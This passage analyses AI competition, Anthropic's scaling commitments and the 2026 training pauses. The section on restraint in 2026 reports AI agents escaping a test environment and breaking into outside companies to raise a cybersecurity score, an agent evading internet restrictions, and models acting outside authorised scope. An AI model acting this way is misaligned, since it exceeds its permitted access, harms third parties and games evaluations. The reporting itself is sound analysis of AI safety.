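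A Reuters investigation, reprinted as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026), named Anthropic as the rival. Four people familiar with the matter said Altman gave the order after hearing rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. OpenAI was already developing an assistant, and its officials had considered launching it alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. The two reports, published more than three years apart, agree on the date and the two-week deadline, so competition probably brought the launch forward. The claim that Anthropic was the competitor depends on unnamed people recalling Altman's motives years later.

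If these accounts are right, Anthropic sped up the release of ChatGPT without publishing or releasing anything, because OpenAI had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Holding Claude back may still have delayed the public excitement by a few months, since a summer release could have started the race even earlier. But to avoid alarming OpenAI, Anthropic would have had to keep its work secret or not build a chatbot.

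ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* recounts that, in response, Google declared a "code red" and hurried to release its own chatbot, Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, and China's technology companies rushed to build competitors. It is harder to know how much later all of this would have happened if OpenAI had waited.

In early 2023, before anyone had reported Anthropic's role, Habryka and Christiano estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI that year, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion. Christiano said he could probably accept this, since it meant an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent, which he thought might bring AGI one or two weeks closer. He guessed one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole, but said he hadn't thought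 about it much. Habryka believed that the extra money would go into AGI research more directly than most AI investment did, and would therefore count for three to five times as much. That alone would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously, and settled on 8 to 16 weeks.

Another contributor thought Habryka's investment figures were far too high, and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in total. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups and other new organisations gives $150 billion, so ChatGPT's $10 billion would be an increase of about 7 per cent. By Christiano's reasoning, AGI would then arrive about three weeks sooner. The disagreement therefore depends less on the total than on Habryka's view of where the money went.

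The later reporting allows a rough check of these estimates. OpenAI released ChatGPT about 15 weeks before GPT-4. If it would otherwise have launched its assistant with GPT-4 to the same reception, hurrying could have brought later progress forward by at most 15 weeks. Habryka's estimate is right only if AGI comes sooner by at least half of that time, and Christiano's only if it comes sooner by about a quarter or less. The lower figures seem more plausible, because publicity in November could not have sped up everything that AGI depends on, such as the design of new chips. But a planned launch in March might have alarmed Google less than the surprise launch in November did, in which case hurrying could have brought progress forward by more than 15 weeks.

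These estimates cover only ChatGPT, so they don't measure how safety-focused developers as a group affected the field. Christiano separately guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. But he called it a wild guess, and he was judging his own work.

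### Claude 3 and the promise not to push the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which TIME called, by some measures, the most capable AI system available to the public. Critics objected that the company had promised not to push the frontier. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". After a conversation with Amodei in October 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen similarly believed that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only the second-best.

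The post granted that this was never a hard public commitment. Anthropic said publicly in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities work, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, thought people had got the impression that the company would stay behind the frontier, when it had actually talked about staying on it. In another LessWrong discussion, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, someone reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and being told that it did not and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art.

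Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think it should push forward. He joined after Claude 3, so his account of the early years is second-hand, but it matches what Moskovitz and Gwern understood. Anthropic probably intended at first not to push the frontier, told people so privately in terms they took as a promise, and never made that promise publicly.

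The evidence that Claude 3 sped AI up is weak. On most comparable tests, it scored below a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in November 2023. Its clearest gain was on a set of very difficult science questions. OpenAI could have learned little from a model roughly level with its own, although it did learn that it had a serious competitor.

*Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that the release may even have slowed AI development. A company with the only first-rate model can charge high prices. If several companies have comparable models, investors expect competition to lower profits, and they split their money because they don't know which company will win. This would reduce investment if investors cared mainly about profits and the total sum were roughly fixed. But Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by May 2024, from backers that included Amazon and Google. Both had reasons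 to want a strong rival to a company allied with Microsoft, so at least some of that money probably added to the total.

### Coding agents and automated research

Anthropic and OpenAI have influenced each other since then. According to Daily Sabah, around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software with little supervision. OpenAI responded by moving more resources into Codex, its own coding product, and focusing more on business customers. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, said each new release from one company leads people to bet on a release from the other.

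This is fairly direct evidence that Anthropic changed what a rival worked on. OpenAI might have moved those resources from one product to another without spending more in total. But coding tools can speed up AI research more than most products can, because AI researchers use them to build the next models.

On the other hand, OpenAI had been working on code generation for years, and by early 2023 Christiano regarded an earlier model, Codex, as a major part of the company's value. Coding agents would therefore have come anyway. Anthropic probably made them useful sooner and intensified competition over them, but there is no evidence from which to estimate how many months sooner.

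Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code by May 2026. How much this sped up research depends on how much of researchers' time had gone into writing code. If they used to spend 40 per cent of their time on it, and Claude now saves them four-fifths of that, the same work would take 68 per cent as long. They would be about one and a half times as fast, rather than five times. The speed-up would be smaller if they had to spend time checking the code, and larger if faster coding let them run experiments they would once have skipped.

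### What trend data can show

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that AI began to progress faster in 2024. The field was therefore not slowing down while safety-focused companies competed in it, but the finding doesn't show what caused the acceleration. By then, companies were spending the money that ChatGPT had attracted on chips and data centres. Anthropic released Claude 3 that spring, and OpenAI introduced reasoning models later in the year. Each of these could have contributed, and they influenced one another.

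Trend data can also miss acceleration. If a company causes every future advance to arrive three months early, progress afterwards continues at the same rate as before. ChatGPT, for example, did more than any other release to start the race, but it hardly changed what the best models could do, because OpenAI built it on a version of GPT-3.5 much like one it had released a few days earlier. Reporting on what companies had planned before they heard about a rival is better evidence than trend data, but there is far less of it.

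### Computing power, warning and the risk of a sudden jump

Defenders of the laboratories often say that growth in computing power set the pace of AI and that no single group changed it much. Christiano described a lasting disagreement with Habryka, in which he thinks fundamentals matter more and Habryka thinks events are more contingent. Christiano argued that if OpenAI's existence, GPT-3, ChatGPT and Google's decisions had each mattered as much as Habryka claimed ChatGPT did, they would add up to far more change than there was to explain. Another contributor pointed out that effects adding up to more than the total isn't necessarily a contradiction. For example, if a company needed both of its founders, each can truthfully say that it would not exist without them.

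Cheaper and better chips made larger models possible regardless of what safety researchers did. But how much companies spent on chips depended on what earlier models had been shown to do. The GPT-2 demonstration helped to raise money for GPT-3, and ChatGPT brought in much more. Growth in computing power therefore does not show that these events were unimportant, since they partly caused it.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the related claim that advancing capabilities does little harm if someone else would soon have done the same. It argues that the harm is greater than it appears, and that a merely plausible argument is not a good enough reason to advance a dangerous technology. The claim's reasoning also reduces the benefits that can be credited to such work. If someone else would have developed RLHF a year later, Christiano's work brought forward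 both the research it made possible and its commercial use by only a year. He accepted this, and replied that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner or in a better way.

A second defence is that early progress gave society warning. TIME credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and he testified to the Senate in July 2023. Christiano thought that getting the warning a week earlier was possibly a good thing, because so little work to reduce the risks was under way in 2018 that losing a week of it mattered little. Habryka feared that regulation would instead become harder, since Microsoft and Google would now both have a large stake in AI. Someone replied that big companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The warning was a real benefit, but it came from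 releasing a chatbot to the public, so it does little to justify training more capable models in private.

The most developed defence concerns unused computing power, called a "hardware overhang". If developers hold back while chips keep improving and accumulating, whoever stops holding back can use the whole stock at once. Capabilities might then jump before anyone has studied the stages in between.

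Suppose that the computing power available for one model doubles every year, and that a dangerous system would need 16 times today's amount. Developers who always use as much as they can will reach it in four years, after working with systems that use two, four and eight times today's amount. Developers who pause for three years can then go straight to eight times, and will still reach the dangerous system in year four. They will have gained no time and lost the chance to learn from two of the three intermediate systems. But if the pause also slows chip production, so that only four times today's amount is available after three years, they will gain a year, because they will not reach the dangerous system until year five.

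Christiano's version of the argument relied on his expectation that most effective safety research would happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, which could show deception and similar faults in a form that people could study. That would make research time late in AI development more valuable than time early on. He also preferred that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a developer that had spent less could increase its spending more quickly. He concluded that these effects would cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

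Any developer, including a reckless one, can use this argument to justify going faster as a precaution. Altman used it in early 2023, when he wrote that shorter timelines might be safer, partly because there would be less unused computing power. He later asked the United Arab Emirates to invest heavily in chip manufacturing, which would increase the computing power available for a jump. The argument also assumes that developers would eventually stop holding back. One reader of Christiano's essay replied that it would be better if everyone agreed not to rush forward at all.

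The argument is stronger for some periods than for others. When OpenAI was building GPT-2 and GPT-3, people were buying the same kinds of chips for games and for mining cryptocurrency, so chips would have kept improving even if language models had stayed small. By 2026, AI companies were paying for much of the growth in computing power. If the leading developers slowed down together now, they would probably also slow the buildup of computing power that could make a sudden jump in AI capabilities possible.

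## What happens to safety commitments when rivals keep going?

The leading developers could slow down together only if each trusted the others to keep a promise that was costing them money. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented test of such a promise. In September 2023 the company pledged to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind, and in February 2026 it withdrew the pledge, citing its competitors.

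### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American government's rules for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

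Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models needed stronger safeguards than it had ready. It would test for danger every three months and each time "effective compute", which counts both computing power and better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute below the danger threshold. If the warning proved justified, training would resume only when the next level's safeguards were in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock it down and consider deleting it.

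Anthropic wrote this with competition in mind. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote meant to avoid a race to the bottom, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it said it would consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible.

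But Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. It only had to get its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it had set up to help keep the company to its mission.

### How Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic widened the exception to its safety commitment before dropping the commitment itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces the change to the policy's second version, of October 2024. In that version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate. The exception no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still described the policy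 as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The main differences from the original are:

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause; publish the risks and the reasons for going ahead |
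| Rivals are careless | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to meet the strictest standards alone |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | The same promise to pause | Delay the most capable models until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Safeguards for future models | Binding, and defined before Anthropic reaches each level | Mostly public goals and recommendations for the whole industry |

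Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the company had not felt that it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, which means it changed the policy because of a situation it expected to face.

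Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models had come close to some thresholds, and no one could tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness, and that a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. The research institute RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

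These difficulties are real, but the original promise was designed for them. The company had agreed to pause if it could not build the safeguards its models needed. The difficulties justify withdrawing that promise only if pausing unilaterally would be useless or harmful, so the argument still depends on what competitors would do.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, then came to view it more favourably. They accept that a company pausing alone could fall behind, and they think that keeping the pledge while relying on its exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk. They would rather Anthropic admitted its limits openly. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that officially breaking a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that it now has to publish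 regular reports on the risks of its models, including some used only internally.

Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would show governments that the company considered the danger serious. They would be less alarmed if it published a report admitting a high risk and defending its decision to go ahead. Williams and Freund also fear that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They aren't more worried partly because they never thought a pause was likely. Other people believed the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that belief.

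In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification gives rivals and the public nothing new to rely on. Amodei later defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 does promise delays, in an appendix that Anthropic's July 2026 version still lists. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is handling the risk well, it will delay until it matches them. It will also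 make a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard that a rival uses at similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay for that.

Anthropic therefore makes no promise to delay when a close rival is careless, which is the main situation the build-it-first argument is about. Its promise to use a lead for safety may also rarely apply, because the company would struggle to find clear evidence that it is ahead.

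OpenAI has a similar provision in its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival, though this requires little if the rival is reckless. These conditions are stricter in some respects than Anthropic's 2024 exception. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

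Conditional promises can help careful companies trust one another, because each knows it will not have to hold back alone. But one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting a high standard. The chance that all four meet it is only 41 per cent, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had done so.

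### Why stopping is hardest when it matters most

A developer loses more by pausing when its rivals are close. A company that is a year ahead can stop for three months and still be first, but a company that is two weeks ahead will lose its lead, and perhaps the investors and customers who pay for its research. Close rivals also give a developer its strongest reason to skip precautions, so a promise to stop is most useful when the developer would lose the most by keeping it.

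The companies reply that the world may be less safe if one developer stops alone. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

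Whether the reply is right depends on how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing one without proper safeguards, and that three months of work would reduce this to 4 per cent. A rival two weeks behind has an unprotected model with a 12 per cent chance. If only the first model to arrive matters, pausing to do the work lets the rival arrive first and raises the risk from 10 per cent to 12 per cent.

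If both models reach the public and either could independently cause a catastrophe, the total risk without a pause is 20.8 per cent. If the careful developer pauses to finish its safeguards, the total falls to 15.5 per cent, even though the rival does not slow down. Pausing would then increase the total risk only if the company's loss of influence on later systems added more than 5 percentage points. The reply is therefore much stronger for a race to one decisive system than for today's market, in which several companies sell dangerous capabilities at once. Both calculations assume that the rival does not slow down in response to the pause.

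### Restraint in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back in 2026 although the competition continued. Anthropic began withholding Mythos in February, the same month it withdrew its promise to pause. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense. The danger was hacking, which had never been a formal category in the RSP and which version 3.0 left out, so Anthropic's published thresholds don't account for the decision.

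Incidents prompted most of the restraint that followed. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. The company also delayed its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier laboratory had publicly slowed a model over cyber concerns, although Anthropic had already held back the release of Mythos.

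OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August while it studied what Altman, quoted in Heath's *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026), called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI's expanded monitoring will continue after the pause, and Heath reported that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the systems it covers.

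Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access during testing, so they had not technically escaped. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model had kept an early belief that it was in a simulation. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after disclosing three incidents in July. Anthropic also briefly stopped its own tests and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

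An Axios report of the same title (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had its product teams stop developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping development altogether.

Some people in the industry credited these pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that more than 1,200 AI company employees had signed. The petition may have made a pause easier to announce, but the incidents explain the timing better. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the petition and hoped that next time companies would act before they lost control of anything.

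OpenAI stopped again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got round internet restrictions on the 20th, and that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI gave no end date, but said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI lost a product but did not fall far behind, as GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index less than eight weeks later.

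Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. This delay is the best candidate for restraint without an immediate scare, but it came only months after the hacking incidents, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's products kept appearing on schedule. The company's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this does not show that investors welcomed it, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Any commercial cost will come later, since pretraining happens long before a product goes on sale.

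The law seems to have had little direct effect on these decisions. The federal review that both companies faced in August was voluntary. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker document for that purpose. Calvin complains that it contains no binding provisions on the models a company uses internally. Fear of lawsuits or new regulation, or conscience, may still have influenced both companies. Amodei concedes that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's sacrifices.

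### Which commitments lasted?

Much of the difference comes from how heavily each commitment burdens the company. Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, found the burden manageable, and kept them when it rewrote the policy. It has been less firm when it risked losing customers or exposing trade secrets. Zarkesh reports that it decided to stop offering zero data retention, under which it keeps no copy of a customer's data, and then reversed the decision under competitive pressure. Both Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators the same access as employees, but have given them less.

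The length of a pause also matters, because developers may accept a delay they expect to survive but not one that could leave them unable to compete. The pauses with a known length lasted weeks or months. The 2023 promise had no time limit, and keeping it could have meant stopping for years if the missing safeguard was security against the best state hackers.

A rival's restraint probably helps, but developers did not always wait for it. Anthropic held Mythos back alone, and no other company is known to have matched its pretraining delay. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training in August, but both had recently had similar accidents. OpenAI announced its pause almost two weeks before Anthropic did, so Anthropic's pause is unlikely to have influenced OpenAI's decision.

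There is little evidence on whether outside checks make commitments last, because no outsider has had the power to enforce them. METR agreed to review the summer's incidents at both companies, but only after they had happened. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and much of it is left out of the public version. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such reviews. Neither METR nor the other reviewers can order Anthropic to stop.

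The original promise never forced a long pause, but Anthropic says that having to meet its own standard led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. Staff who cannot launch a model until a safeguard works have a strong reason to finish it. Anthropic hopes its new public goals will have the same effect, but missing one will embarrass the company without stopping a launch.

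The promise came closest to being tested in February 2025. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei delayed the release to run more tests and later called the decision "painful". After almost a week, the tests showed that the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared, and Anthropic released it, so it is not known how long the company would have waited if the staff had been right.

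## Does believing oneself the safest developer distort judgement?

Anthropic's leaders decided for themselves whether to delay Claude 3.7 Sonnet, how long to withhold Mythos and when to drop the promise to pause. They did so believing their company was more careful than its rivals. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to late summer 2026, thinks this belief makes it harder for the company to judge itself and its rivals fairly.

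### Zarkesh's argument

At Anthropic, Zarkesh did reinforcement learning research and then led an internal research infrastructure team. He left partly because of doubts about the company's effect on the world, which grew over the next three months as he talked to employees of other laboratories, people in AI safety and journalists. He then wrote his letter to his former colleagues.

Zarkesh starts from a premise he considers sincere, that people at Anthropic understand the dangers of AI deeply and will make sacrifices to avoid them. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead. But a precaution that slows the company down then seems morally as well as commercially harmful, which makes it easier to compromise on safety to stay at the frontier. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case people seemed to need before they would risk falling behind. One of his examples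 is the company's withdrawal of its promise to pause.

Anthropic can justify its speed on safety grounds only if the developers it is trying to beat would do worse. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially Sam Altman and OpenAI.

Zarkesh thinks individuals feel the same pressure. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and that possibility is harder to dismiss the better they think of their rivals. He didn't recognise the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left, because the intelligent, well-meaning people around him shared many of his biases.

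Zarkesh mainly fears that distrust will prevent cooperation just as it becomes possible. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and supported both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Zarkesh calls Anthropic's views of its competitors and of China dogmatic and hawkish, and believes they have held back national and international agreements. He also argues that Anthropic's safety standards may have little influence on other laboratories if the companies don't trust one another (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026). If he is right, distrust also weakens the race to the top.

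Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents on safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research and working with politicians on regulation. He also praises its decisions to embed outside evaluators, delay its next pretraining run and move a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. He doesn't ask the company to close. He thinks that it is in an extraordinary position to improve how AI develops, and that it no longer needs a low opinion of its competitors to justify its existence.

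### OpenAI's published losses

Zarkesh's example of a rival acting in good faith is OpenAI, which published figures in November 2026 on how well its models since GPT-3.5 had learned to predict text during pretraining. Pachocki disclosed these figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* as losses, so lower numbers mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki hopes that developers will use such figures to help set common limits. He acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

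Zarkesh calls the disclosure an "olive branch", because laboratories guard this information and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He also acknowledges that a limit based on this measure might help OpenAI compete. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues that the numbers can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. The disclosure is therefore evidence that OpenAI will give up something to make coordination easier, but not that it would accept a large loss.

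Microsoft soon reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models, using OpenAI's test data with permission. Anthropic did not immediately follow. Zarkesh worries about this kind of situation, in which Anthropic could find reasonable objections to any proposed measure and might not know whether competition was influencing them. There are reasonable objections to this one. Pachocki himself notes that developers use different test data, and that the loss misses the large gains from training models to reason before they answer. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do, although Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative.

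Mowshowitz also suggests an innocent explanation. Anthropic had just listed its shares, so securities law restricted what it could say until 14 December, and investors might have asked why such a figure was missing from its prospectus. Amodei still published a long essay on pacing on 30 November, but a new technical figure could carry more legal risk. Anthropic's failure to publish its losses in those weeks is therefore weak evidence of bias. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic refused after the restrictions ended and offered no specific alternative.

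### The unilateralist's curse

Zarkesh describes a bias, but well-meaning people can take a harmful step too often even when none of them is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which anyone can take some step alone. All of them care about the common good, and each independently estimates the step's value, some too high and others too low. If the step is harmful, one person who mistakenly judges it helpful is enough to cause the harm.

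This is the unilateralist's curse, which resembles the winner's curse in auctions. The winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Stuart Armstrong, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016).

Suppose that a step is harmful by one unit and that each actor goes ahead if it judges the step beneficial. The actors' errors in estimating the step's value are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one unit. A single actor goes ahead only if it overrates the step by more than one unit, which happens 16 per cent of the time. Five actors all hold back about 42 per cent of the time (0.84 to the fifth power), so at least one goes ahead 58 per cent of the time.

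This calculation assumes that the actors' errors are independent. The founders of AI laboratories have read many of the same arguments, and some have worked together, so their errors are probably correlated. The table keeps the same harmful step and varies only how the five estimates err.

| Errors in the five estimates | A given actor goes ahead | At least one of five goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 58% |
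| Partly shared (a correlation of 0.5) | 16% | 41% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% |
| Independent, but everyone is also one unit too optimistic | 50% | 97% |

Shared errors make it less likely that one actor will go ahead when the others hold back, but they also make agreement less reassuring. If five people have made the same mistake, their agreement adds nothing to what any one of them knew. Shared optimism is worse, because it makes the harmful step almost certain.

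Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor should imagine being the only one willing to go ahead. The others would then have considered the step and declined, which is a reason to doubt one's own estimate. In their example, harmful and helpful steps are equally common, and the best rule for four actors is that each goes ahead only if it estimates the step's benefit at more than one unit. The chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step then falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while a step that would do one unit of good still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. Another remedy is a majority vote, which would approve the harmful step only 3 per cent of the time with five actors and independent errors.

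Neither remedy fits the AI race well, because several developers are already building and might well vote to continue. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that such a vote excludes people who could have gained the ability to act but chose not to because they thought acting was a bad idea. People who considered advanced AI too dangerous to build are less likely to be running AI laboratories. The curse applies more directly when one developer can take a step that changes the race for everyone, as OpenAI did when it released ChatGPT.

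The curse can also block a good step if everyone must agree to it. Suppose that four laboratories must all accept an agreement that would actually do one unit of good, and that they make the same independent errors as before. At least one will reject it 50 per cent of the time. If distrust makes the agreement look half a unit worse to each laboratory, that rises to 77 per cent. Moderate distrust in every laboratory could therefore be enough to support Zarkesh's concern about cooperation, even if Anthropic is not unusually suspicious.

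People who act alone have also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to others might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this point. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes more readily than the failures. The historical average is also a poor guide to AI if the worst outcome would be irreversible.

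### When several laboratories each think they are the safest

Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Developers who want to be the first to build a dangerous technology reject that assumption, because they think the technology will be safer in their hands. But they can also misjudge how careful they are, and those who overestimate their own care are more likely to go ahead.

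Suppose five groups are equally careful, but each misjudges how much safer it is than the others by a random amount with a standard deviation of one unit. Each will start a laboratory only if it thinks it is at least one unit safer. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group does so is again 58 per cent. Groups that start a laboratory overrate themselves by 1.5 units on average, even though none is dishonest or biased towards itself. Anyone who looked only at these laboratories would find that every founder sincerely but wrongly believed theirs was safer.

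Some groups are more careful than others, so a group's opinion of its own safety is some evidence of how safe it is. If the true differences between groups are about as large as the errors in judging them, a group that thinks it is safer than average should expect its real advantage to be about half its estimate. It should lower the estimate further if people tend to flatter themselves.

Outsiders can compare a company with its rivals without relying on its opinion of itself. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the columnist Parmy Olson writes that Anthropic doesn't appear to have many more safety staff than its rivals, and that it refused to let a British AI security agency test its latest model. She gives no staffing figures, and headcount doesn't measure influence. Her claim that Anthropic was not slowing down was also too strong, because it had already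 paused some of its training. But the staffing comparison suggests that the safety gap between Anthropic and its rivals may be smaller than the company's reputation implies.

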